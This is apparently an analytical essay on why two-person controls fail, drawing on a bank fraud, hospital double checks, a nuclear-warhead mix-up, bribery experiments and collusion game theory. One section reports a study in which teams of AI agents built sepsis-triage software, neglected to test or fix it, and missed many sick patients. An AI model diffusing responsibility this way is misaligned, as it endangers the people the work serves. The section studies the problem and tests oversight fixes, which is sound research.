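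PNB had a chance to stop those 150 letters, which date from February to May 2017. In August 2016 India's central bank warned banks about a similar fraud elsewhere, in which staff had sent unauthorized guarantees over SWIFT. It advised them to consider linking SWIFT to their ledgers and requiring a third level of authorization for large transactions. A third authorizer would have been another person for Modi's companies to win over, while an automatic link would have recorded each letter without relying on anyone in the department to be honest. PNB's computer department decided to wait for a planned software upgrade before building the link, and the chief executive approved the delay. When the central bank asked about this again that October, PNB replied, falsely, that staff sent SWIFT messages only after making the ledger entry.

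The two-person control failed at the branch, and several other checks that might have caught the fraud also missed it. The auditors assigned to the branch reported nothing wrong. PNB's policy was to rotate staff, but Shetty stayed in one post for seven years despite three transfer orders, according to BloombergQuint's *Punjab National Bank’s Internal Probe On Nirav Modi Scam Names 54 Officers*. A central bank report described by The Wire found that PNB's internal audits had not commented on the failure to rotate staff, although its policy required them to. According to Onmanorama, PNB's 162-page inquiry concluded that a few employees may have run the fraud but that weak monitoring in many parts of the bank had let it continue.

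If the prosecutors are right, Shetty's cooperation was cheap. They allege that people at the companies paid 22.8 million rupees (about $350,000) into accounts belonging to Shetty's friends and relatives, which is around 35 cents for every $1,000 of the unpaid letters. Shetty admitted issuing letters but denied gaining from them, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). Even if the payments were made as alleged, Shetty might have accepted less.

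Modi's lawyers disputed this account in London, arguing that the letters were an ordinary credit arrangement, operated openly for years and known to PNB at the highest levels. On that view, nobody had deceived the bank and there was no secret collusion. The magistrate found this implausible, given the missing ledger entries and the size of the unsecured debt, and concluded that Modi had a case to answer, which is a lower standard than proof of guilt. In March 2026 a British court refused to reopen Modi's extradition appeal, as 3 Raymond Buildings' *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026) reports.

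The scheme began to fail after Shetty retired in May 2017. Supriya Sakhare, who took over some of the import work, issued six more letters that autumn but could not enter them in the ledger because of system errors. Sakhare told investigators that in December a manager said Modi had asked for more letters without ledger entries, as under Shetty. She became worried about the six letters and finally managed to enter them on 11 January. When the companies asked for new letters a few days later, a senior manager demanded a cash deposit for the full amount. The companies objected that they had never had to provide one. Staff then found that eight of Shetty's old letters were about to fall due and were not in the ledger.

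## Why do second checks stop being independent when nobody is colluding?

A second check can also fail when both people are honest. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a drug before a patient receives it. One children's hospital in Sydney requires more than a thousand of these checks a day, and researchers can compare what each patient received with what the doctor ordered.

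### Priming

In an independent double check, each nurse reads the chart, works out the dose and inspects the drug without knowing what the other found. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect. Suppose a nurse misreads an order for 5 mg as 50 mg, draws up 50 mg and asks a colleague to confirm that the syringe holds 50 mg. The colleague sees 50 mg and agrees. Both nurses now vouch for the dose, but only the first has read the order.

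In 2016 researchers at the Sydney hospital shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, but only 36 (1.0%) got one. The nurses did a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%. The policy stressed independence and set out the procedure step by step with a flow chart, although some nurses may never have read it.

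The researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one, which was not a significant difference. Both figures are high because any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error. The group without a complete check had only 231 doses, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

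Double checking looked better where it was optional. Nurses chose it for 416 of 1,577 such doses and made 29 errors per 100 doses with it, compared with 37 without it, a statistically significant difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, so a check may help when someone has a real doubt. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse with time to ask may make fewer errors anyway.

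Priming can happen in any two-person control. A clerk who sends a payment for release with the note "£48,000, as agreed" gives the checker a figure to look for, even if the invoice is for £4,800. A single false display can prime both controllers.

### How far pairs fall short of independence

In March 2026 researchers reported a randomised trial comparing single checks with double checks that were meant to be independent. Working in pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave drugs with planted errors in 41 simulated sessions. Each pair used both methods, in random order. The nurses found 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with double checks, which took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

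A lone nurse therefore misses 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses' misses were independent, both would miss 0.337² = 11.4%, and the pair would find 88.6%. The pairs in the trial missed 22.3%, about twice as many. Solving the earlier correlation formula for r gives

r = (0.223 − 0.114) / (0.337 × 0.663) ≈ 0.49.

This is close to what nuclear analysts call high dependence, in which a nurse who finds two thirds of all errors alone would find only about one third of those a partner had missed. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study with a similar result. There were 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with single checking and 2.12 with double checking, so the second nurse apparently stopped about 29% of the errors that would otherwise have got through.

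The calculation behind the 0.49 figure assumes that each nurse works as hard in a pair as alone, so the figure doesn't directly measure how much two nurses influence each other. If both worked less hard in a pair and each found only 53% of the errors, the pair would still find 77.7% with no correlation.

The calculation also leaves out differences in how hard errors are to spot. Suppose that half of the errors are so obvious that no nurse misses them, and half are so subtle that a nurse misses two in three. One nurse would then find 67% of the errors, and two nurses with no contact would find 78%. These figures almost exactly match the trial's results, even though neither nurse influences the other or makes less effort. The real explanation is probably a mixture of these causes, and the overall percentages can't show how much each contributed.

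The results by experience are more informative. Nurses with at least five years' experience found 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double checks, which implies a correlation of only about 0.17. Less experienced nurses found 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks. That drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that double checks helped this group.

Even perfect correlation between two checkers' misses can't make double checking worse than single checking. A pair misses an error only if both members miss it, so it can't miss more errors than either member does. If the drop among early-career nurses is real, they must have individually performed worse in pairs than alone.

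### Social loafing

In the trial, early-career nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Social loafing is a loss of effort when people share a task. For example, people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews evidence that loafing is greater when nobody can judge individual contributions, when a partner is good at the task, and when the contributions duplicate each other, as they do by design in a double check.

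However, people don't always loaf when someone else is also checking. Cymek asked people to search simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. When the partners couldn't see each other's marks, there was no sign of loafing. People working alone found 40% of the targets. At that rate, two independent inspectors should find 65% between them, and the pairs found 71%.

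In another experiment, the second inspectors could see marks that supposedly came from their partner but actually came from a script. The script placed the marks correctly for the first three quarters of the session, then stopped placing them. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. When the marks stopped, the second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone did, and the pairs again did slightly better than two independent solo inspectors would. The pairs may have done better because the first inspectors knew a colleague would see their work and took more care.

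These partners were strangers who never spoke, and their computers weren't connected. The experiments suggest that knowing about another check does not by itself make people careless. Colleagues who have worked together for years have more reason to relax. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when the previous reader was less reliable. A checker may therefore do a worse job when the maker is excellent.

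### Deference

A checker who spots an error still has to speak up and persuade the other person. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that double checking helped nurses detect more errors in a simulation, although they still missed many. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organization, points out that some inexperienced nurses in the trial suspected an error, but a more experienced partner dissuaded them from acting on it. The second check did harm in those cases, because a nurse working alone might have stopped.

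*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) is a systematic review that covers 14 studies of why nurses do or don't carry out double checks and how hospitals have tried to improve adherence. In one study, junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. In another, graduate nurses skipped checks more often when they saw senior nurses skipping them, and nurses in general were less likely to double-check when they had confidence in their colleagues.

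If a junior controller always defers to the senior one, the pair fails whenever the senior does, however skilled the junior is. Pairing a novice with an expert therefore risks deference as well as gaps in the novice's knowledge. That deference also makes it easy for a dishonest senior controller to overcome an honest partner's objections.

### Time pressure and habit

Nurses also have practical reasons for skipping checks. In a British survey of 48 nurses that Zhao and colleagues include, 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% named staff shortages and workload, and 65% said that a second nurse was sometimes unavailable. Observers in a British children's hospital found that nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently calculated the dose only 30% of the time. That calculation is one of the best chances to catch a tenfold error, and two signatures on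 the chart wouldn't show that it had been skipped.

Repetition can also turn a check into a formality. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff gave an opioid while avoiding planted hazards, participants typically performed only one of the seven items in the double check. Just under half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30% completed any other item.

The problem may be worse for fraud or sabotage, because a checker can go for years without seeing a case. Cymek notes that people searching for rare targets tend to miss them, and that airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans partly for this reason. A bank could similarly plant false payments, which would also show whether its checkers are looking.

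### Fewer checks, done properly

The evidence led to a dispute over whether hospitals should require double checks so widely. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and concluded there was too little evidence to say that double checking reduces errors or harm. They rated only three of the studies as good. One found a significant reduction in errors, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks.

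ISMP replied in September 2019 that poor evidence is no reason to abandon double checking. It read both of the good studies that measured effectiveness as favourable, and noted that all seven studies that tested for an effect had found fewer errors with double checking. Most of the research also covered every kind of drug, or didn't separate independent checks from primed ones. ISMP recommends independent checks only for a few high-risk drugs and tasks, where an error could be catastrophic. It expects a few well-placed checks to work better than many hurried ones, and advises hospitals to consider stronger measures first, such as barcode scanning.

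The 2026 trial supports part of this argument, since independent checks found more errors overall. But it suggests that hospitals would need to choose the checkers as carefully as they choose which drugs to check. ISMP's count of seven favourable studies is less convincing, because several weak studies can share the same bias.

Zhao and colleagues also favour limiting the requirement to higher-risk situations and giving nurses enough time and staff to meet it. Hospitals that tried reminders, training and barcode-supported audits report that nurses did the checks more often. The review found the evaluations of these measures limited and inconsistent, and nurses who check more often don't necessarily check more carefully.

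### When more guards do less

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. The design researcher Don Norman (2004) summarizes the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less*: one cause can disable all the guards, each guard may shirk because others are on duty, and people who feel safer may take more risks.

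Confidence in backups can also lead people to dismiss a warning. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts that the aviation industry once considered the failure of all four engines on a Boeing 747 so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The crew restarted them after the aircraft descended out of the ash.

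How much shirking matters depends on how quickly effort falls as the group grows. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, describes Sagan's model. A single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with a milder assumption, under which each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. If any one guard can stop an attack and the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping it is:

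| Guards | No shirking | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each keeps 85% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0% | 91% |

Two guards are better than one under either assumption, although shirking takes away a third to a half of the gain. The results differ much more for larger groups. Bunn thinks a total collapse at six guards is implausible, given how many sites use large guard forces. He also points out that no public data show the true rate of decline. Mock attacks could provide such data, but guards who know they are being tested may not shirk. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system using Sagan's hypotheses and found support for two of the three, but a simulation can't replace the missing data.

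Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because some switches were upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers might have been more likely to catch the error, but the fault may also have been hard for anyone to see.

### The warheads at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. It was supposed to carry twelve cruise missiles without warheads, six under each wing. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot had changed which missiles to send, but the crews' daily documents still listed the original ones. Six of the original missiles still had their warheads, and the missiles looked the same from the outside.

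Four groups should have caught the mistake. The crew that opened the storage facility did not check the missiles properly. The towing crew, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew then failed to carry out their own checks as the procedure required. Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the Air Force's inquiry, found that the navigator, who was supposed to inspect every missile, looked at only one, under the right wing, where none of the missiles had a warhead.

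The four checks were not independent because the groups all expected to find no warheads, just as a nurse who hears the dose before checking it expects to find that dose. They had also picked up similar habits. The initial check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but crews had started attaching the tow vehicle before it was finished. A single sheet of paper had replaced the signs and orange cones that once marked missiles without warheads. Some crews did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required a physical check.

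Raaberg describes the same problem among the staff who planned the work: "They trusted each other, but never verified the information they received." When the aircraft reached Barksdale, a crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. Nobody had planned the transfer, but someone who wanted to move a warhead might have got it past the same four groups by changing one schedule.

### Teams of AI agents

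AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also leave a problem for others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, using five models from the AI company Anthropic. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

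With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Since the single agent and the team used the same model, a blind spot in the model can't explain the difference.

The researchers then used another AI model to look for signs of diffused responsibility in the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix this. Together these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between single agents and teams. The evidence was weaker for a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The gap was 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently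 explained part of it for only one model. Some of the agents' inaction was reasonable, because they were following instructions to work on one part of the program.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable solution was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to give the team a written safety specification. All the agents were cooperative versions of Claude, so other models, or agents under attack, may behave differently. Putting one agent in charge of safety may prevent neglect, but an attacker then knows which agent to target.

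### When one approval is automatic

A careless second check may still catch some honest mistakes, but an adversary can plan around it. If the checker releases whatever the maker enters, the adversary only needs to compromise the maker. The earlier pair of controllers had reservation prices of $200,000 and $500,000. If the cheaper one enters the payments and the other signs without looking, the adversary gets both signatures for $200,000 instead of $700,000. If either can enter a payment and each automatically approves the other's, the adversary can bribe whichever is cheaper or easier to approach.

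The maker will probably know how careful the checker is. A maker who has seen the checker approve hundreds of payments without opening an invoice can tell the adversary that there is no need to bribe the checker too.

Occasional scrutiny works better against repeated thefts than against a single one. Suppose the checker examines a random quarter of payments and recognizes any false one among them. A single false payment then gets through 75% of the time, but ten in a row all get through only about 6% of the time. A thief who needs many small payments will probably be caught, while someone who needs only one large transfer, or one vial from a laboratory freezer, has a good chance of success.

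## Is it harder to bribe two officials than one?

When both controllers are paying attention, a briber has to win over both of them. Anti-corruption bodies recommend the four-eyes principle partly because they expect this to be harder than bribing one official, and it should be if the two decide independently. Economists have tested this in laboratory experiments, with volunteers playing bribers and officials for small sums. In some experiments, the pairs were more corrupt than officials who decided alone.

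### A bribery game with a veto

The first test of the principle on officials came from the University of Munich, where Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 participants play a game worth five euro cents a point. In its basic form, one person plays a briber and another an official, and each round has up to three steps:

1. The briber has 12 points and offers the official any number of them. The experimenter triples the offer, on the reasoning that money means more to a poor official than to a wealthy firm.
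2. The official accepts or rejects. An official who accepts keeps the tripled amount. One who rejects keeps only the original amount, and the rest goes to the public.
3. An official who has accepted then delivers the favour or defects. Delivering gives the briber 16 points but costs the official 4 and the public 24. Defecting costs the official nothing and the public 4.

With a bribe of 5 points, for example, the official receives 15, pays 4 to deliver and comes out 11 ahead. The briber pays 5, gains 16 and also comes out 11 ahead. The public loses 24. In some sessions the "public" was four other participants, and in others it was a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Behaviour didn't differ significantly between the two.

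Players in the role of official delivered fairly often, even though nobody could enforce the deal and a selfish official would take the money and deliver nothing. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who delivered could hope for another bribe. In theory, that hope gives a selfish official no reason to deliver, because nobody has a selfish reason to deliver in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

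When two officials decided together, each first chose without seeing the other's choice. If they disagreed, they saw both choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for one minute. If they did not agree after that, the computer rejected the bribe or withheld the favour, so either official could veto the corrupt choice.

Schikora ran four versions of the game, with 48 participants in each:

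| Who decides | What each official receives | Average bribe offered | Rounds ending in a corrupt deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, facing one briber | The whole tripled bribe | 3.18 points | 25% |
| One official, facing two bribers in turn | The whole tripled bribe | 3.16 points | 25% |
| Two officials, facing one briber | The whole tripled bribe | 3.58 points | 47% |
| Two officials, facing two bribers | Half the tripled bribe | 4.15 points | 42% |

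Giving both officials the whole bribe is unrealistic, but it leaves each with the same incentives as an official who decides alone, so any difference must come from deciding together. The last version is closer to real life because the officials split the bribe, although they also split the cost of delivering.

If the officials in a pair decided independently, the chance of a corrupt deal would be the product of their individual chances, 25% × 25%, or about 6%. The prediction should be somewhat higher because both officials see the same bribe, and a generous one tempts both, but it is still far below the 47% and 42% that the pairs reached.

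A gap as large as the one between 25% and 47% would arise by chance about 3% of the time if pairing made no difference (p = 0.034). The pairs who split the bribe also made corrupt deals significantly more often than single officials in either version (p = 0.002 and p = 0.042). Splitting the bribe seems to have restrained the pairs a little, but the difference between 47% and 42% is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.082). These tests rest on only 28 pairs of officials.

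Bribers offered only about 30% more when two officials had to split the money. They would have had to double the bribe for each official to receive as much as a lone official.

### Why the veto didn't help

The veto did little to prevent corrupt deals because the reluctant official usually gave way when the two disagreed. When each official received the whole bribe, both chose to deliver at the first attempt in 24% of rounds, and they disagreed in another 32%. If these first choices had been final, every disagreement would have blocked the deal, and the pairs would have made corrupt deals in 24% of rounds, about as often as one official. Instead, the reluctant official gave way in 73% of the disagreements. When the officials split the bribe, the figure was 53%.

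The same figures imply that each member of a pair initially chose to deliver about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for officials who decided alone. Pair members were therefore more likely to choose to deliver even before either gave way to the other, although some of the difference may be due to earlier rounds, in which partners had already persuaded each other.

If the two officials disagreed twice, they could discuss the decision. Schikora classified the 132 statements that 22 of the pairs exchanged. About 56% concerned how to gain the most from the briber, usually by granting the favour so that the bribes would continue, and sometimes by withholding it to get a larger bribe next time. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone mentioned harm, a message supporting cooperation with the briber followed more than three quarters of the time, and 82% of those cases ended in a corrupt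 deal.

The pairs also bargained better. In Schikora's statistical model, a 2-point bribe bought the favour about 15% of the time from a lone official and 7–9% of the time from a pair. An 8-point bribe bought it 56% of the time from a lone official and about 70% from a pair. The pairs taught the briber to pay more by punishing small bribes and rewarding large ones. This fits a theory that groups adopt whichever argument best serves their members' interests. Here that was the argument for continued bribery, which made everyone in the game richer except the public.

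It's less clear how much of this was due to persuasion. Some officials may have switched because they saw their partner's choice before either had typed a message, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The lone officials were also not necessarily more honest, because a deal failed both when an official refused the bribe and when an official took the money and did nothing. Pairs and lone officials did not differ significantly in how they responded to the offer. The gap arose afterwards, when pairs kept their side of the bargain more often. That matters a good deal to a briber who has to pay in advance. A briber who pays only once the act is done doesn't have this problem, and might have found a lone official much easier to bribe than the 25% suggests.

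### Experiments that disagree

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar effect in larger groups. Three people had to agree on whether to offer a bribe, and three on whether to accept it. The published data, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), cover 504 students from the universities of Kassel in Germany and Nankai in China. In both countries, groups offered and accepted bribes more readily than individuals, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. The most corrupt groups were all-male in Germany but mixed in China, so employers can't draw a simple rule from these results about whom to pair.

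Other experiments found that a second person helped or made no difference. In Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's *Do two bribe less than one?* (2019), two people had to agree before they could bribe a single official. Requiring agreement had no effect when they played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. One possible reason is that a briber who has paid a bribe and got nothing in return may give up, and the bribes stop if either person does. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, also found that the four-eyes principle helped prevent corruption, at least until an informed intermediary joined the game.

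The largest test outside bribery found no significant difference between people deciding alone and in pairs. *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle* (Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues, 2024) asked 222 students and 186 finance professionals how much they would take from 16 strangers, from nothing to everything the strangers had. Each participant decided once alone and once with a partner. Partners could chat and had to agree. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in sixteen, and a professional among them could take up to €300. Students took 69% both alone and in pairs. Professionals took 64% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers analysed the data in 960 reasonable ways, and none showed a significant effect of deciding in pairs.

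The study did not involve a briber, nobody needed to keep a promise, and a partner who wanted to take less had no automatic veto. It is still a good reason not to assume that pairs are always more selfish than individuals. It also suggests that deciding with a colleague doesn't make finance professionals, who work under the four-eyes principle, behave much better.

### Does talking make the difference?

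Bühren and colleagues let the people deciding together talk to each other, as did Schikora, but Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch did not. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper at the University of Passau, Horten (2018) tested whether this difference could explain the conflicting results. A firm could offer two officials a fixed bribe, which took effect only if both accepted. In one version the officials decided without contact, and in the other they could first chat for 30 seconds. The 177 participants met new partners in each of five rounds.

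Chatting hardly changed how often each official accepted a bribe (50% without a chat, 52% with one), but it raised the share of bribes that both accepted from 25% to 41%, a significant difference. The 25% is exactly what independent decisions would produce (50% × 50%). With a chat, independent decisions would produce 27%, and the actual 41% implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the two officials' decisions.

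The chat made the officials agree more often, both to accept bribes and to refuse them. Both refused 38% of the bribes after a chat, compared with 25% without one, and disagreements fell from half of all cases to about a fifth. Most messages were short and just stated a decision or asked for the partner's. But more agreement weakens a two-person control even when the officials aren't agreeing to cheat, because the control works by blocking the deal whenever they disagree.

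The evidence is fairly weak. Horten had no money for payments, so participants received snacks, and the "harm to society" was a blank sheet of paper that the experimenter tore up. Firms also offered bribes less often when the officials could chat (54% of the time, compared with 67%). Across all opportunities for a bribe, both officials accepted in 22% of cases with chat and 17% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

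Coordination also can't fully explain the Munich results, because even perfect correlation can't make a pair worse than one of its members. In Passau, perfect correlation would have raised joint acceptance to 52% at most. The Munich pairs did worse than one official, so their members must have become more willing to make corrupt deals than people deciding alone.

### Sharing the gain and the blame

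People may be more willing to act corruptly with a partner partly because the partner shares the responsibility. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) compared two games with identical outcomes. In one, a citizen offers a bribe, and if an official accepts it, the citizen and the official each go from 100 points to 120 while a third person drops to 60. In the other, the official can bring about the same result alone by embezzling. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to accept the bribe than to embezzle, even though their own decision settled the outcome in both games.

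Verbel attributes the difference to shared responsibility. The difference may also arise because people find it awkward to refuse someone who has just made them an offer. Either explanation would be a concern for a two-person control, because a colleague who suggests a fraud both shares the blame and has to be turned down in person. But the partner in this experiment was the briber, so the results don't directly show how two controllers would treat each other.

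Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that people also cheat more when others share the gain, and may tell themselves that they are helping their partner while they discount the harm to people further away. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Weisel and Shalvi used to study this in 2015. One player rolls a die and reports the number, then a second player sees the report, rolls and reports too. Both are paid only if the numbers match, and higher numbers pay more. Honest pairs would match one time in six, but real pairs reported matches far more often, and people lied more than they did in a version they played alone.

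In a later experiment by Gross and others, participants could change partners. Some reported their own rolls honestly but stayed with a partner who kept producing suspicious matches, and so profited from the partner's lies. A controller might similarly follow the rules but avoid asking about a colleague whose cheating benefits them both.

Many researchers have since used similar games. *Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in 21 kinds of task. In a summary for *Scientific American*, Leib writes that dishonesty spreads from one partner to the other, and that groups are more honest when they believe their lies hurt somebody. Cheating in the dice game costs only the experimenter, so the game probably exaggerates how readily two people would cheat an identifiable victim. Still, some of the Munich pairs cheated knowing that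 they were taking money from Doctors Without Borders.

These games reward cheats for cooperating and give neither partner a reason to betray the other. Real accomplices have to worry that a partner will betray them or report them.

### What small stakes can show

The average bribe in Munich was worth about 20 cents, and participants went home with about €14 on average. The instructions were worded neutrally and didn't mention corruption. Nobody risked losing a job or going to prison; a fixed cost of 4 points, or 20 cents, represented those risks. Experiments like this can't show how often a bank officer would take a bribe, and the acceptance rates of 25% to 50% are surely far higher than they would be among vetted officials guarding something dangerous.

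Laboratory games are better suited to comparing people who decide alone with people who decide in pairs, because both face the same artificial conditions. Schikora (2010), in *Four Essays on Corruption and Cooperation*, defends such games by citing research in which the results of corruption experiments held outside the laboratory. But the comparison might not hold at higher stakes. A student who gives in to a partner loses nothing, while an officer who does so commits a crime in front of a witness, which may make people either more careful or more loyal to each other. The participants were also strangers, and controllers who have shared an office for years may find it harder to refuse each other.

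The 6% predicted by independence is a poor guide once two officials can influence each other, but the evidence does not support a general claim that two are easier to bribe than one. The details of the rule matter more than the number of people. In Passau, officials who met new partners each round and decided without contact behaved just as independence predicts. In Munich, the pairs had a formal veto, but they also kept the same partner and briber for ten rounds, both benefited from the bribe, and they were told when they disagreed and invited to reconsider.

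Repeated dealings probably helped the Munich bribers most, because officials who delivered could expect to be paid again. The long relationship that prosecutors describe at Punjab National Bank gave both sides the same incentive. Someone who wants one missile launched or one vial stolen can't promise further bribes for the same favour, so they would have to win the controllers over some other way.

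Of these features, the chance to reconsider may be the easiest to remove. A bank could have each controller record a decision before seeing the other's, and treat a single refusal as final until someone outside the pair reviews it. This might have cut corrupt deals in Munich from 47% to 24%, judging by the first choices there, although people might choose differently if they knew they had only one chance. It would do less to stop two colleagues who can agree on what to do before either records a decision.

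## Why do would-be colluders distrust each other, and when do they not?

Before two colleagues can agree to break a rule, one of them has to suggest it, and if the other is honest, the proposer has described a criminal plan to a witness. If the other is interested, they have to agree on a price without knowing what each would accept. Each must then rely on a promise that no court will enforce. Either can take the money and do nothing, report the deal to escape punishment, or threaten to report it unless the other pays more.

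The risk of being reported for proposing a fraud can be enough to prevent collusion. Suppose a bank officer expects to gain $50,000 from a fraud with a colleague, but would lose a job worth $300,000 if the colleague reported the suggestion. Suggesting the fraud is worthwhile only if the chance of a report is below one in seven. If two officers would both gladly take part, but each sees a one-in-five chance that the other would report them, neither will suggest it or learn that the other is willing.

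In *A discussion of co-offending behaviours, social bonds and implications for auditing practice*, Maulidi and Muftah Ali (2025) make a similar argument after interviewing civil servants in an Indonesian regional government. They argue that doubt about a colleague's honesty discourages joint fraud and makes it less likely that everyone in an office turns corrupt because they expect their colleagues to be corrupt. The interviews can't show how strong this effect is.

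### A game for two controllers

Once two controllers have made a deal, each must decide whether to stay silent or report the other. Suppose each receives a $100,000 bribe for approving a false payment. If both stay silent, investigators still have a 10% chance of catching them, in which case each hands back the bribe and loses a further $400,000. Mutual silence is then worth an average of 90% × $100,000 − 10% × $400,000 = $50,000 to each.

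Suppose also that the first to report goes unpunished but gives up the bribe, while the other bears the full loss. If both try to report, each has an even chance of being first. One controller's expected results are:

| Own choice | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $50,000 | −$400,000 |
| Report, with no reward | $0 | −$200,000 |
| Report, with an $80,000 reward | $80,000 | −$160,000 |

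Without a reward, the best choice depends on what the partner will do. Silence is better than reporting if the chance that the partner reports is below 20%. But a cautious person would want more assurance before joining, because the deal loses money on average if that chance exceeds one in nine (about 11%).

An $80,000 reward makes reporting the better choice whatever the partner does. Two controllers who understand this will both expect to be betrayed, so neither has a reason to collude. A controller might still agree to a deal just to report it and collect the reward, which is another reason not to propose one.

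Repetition can restore the deal. Suppose the two can commit the same fraud again and again, but a report ends the arrangement. If the chance of another round is always d, staying silent is worth

$50,000 / (1 − d).

Silence is worth more than the $80,000 reward when d is above 37.5%. If the arrangement would end only if the colluders were caught, d is 90% and silence is worth $500,000, over six times the reward. A one-off theft or missile launch offers no such future income.

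Even then, each controller may be able to deter the other from reporting. Suppose each can prove that the other committed an older fraud, which the immunity doesn't cover and which would cost the culprit $150,000. Reporting a partner who has stayed silent now brings in $80,000 but costs $150,000 when the partner retaliates, so silence is better again. The threat is believable because a controller who has already lost everything has little reason not to retaliate. If the authorities offer no immunity, the current scheme is itself a deterrent, since exposing the partner means confessing.

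Immunity therefore weakens this mutual blackmail. It also makes extortion easier, because a controller who can report safely can credibly demand a larger share.

### Not knowing the other's price

Much of the economic theory of collusion goes back to Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). In Tirole's model, an employer relies on a supervisor for information about a worker, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide it. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it. That can be expensive, and Tirole argues that such collusion may considerably reduce supervision and communication within an organization.

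The worker can also pay the supervisor in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the employer can ignore it if supervision is cheap and likely to reveal something. In a bank, a worker could bribe a checker to release payments without opening them. This may be harder to punish than knowingly approving a false payment, because the checker can claim to have been careless.

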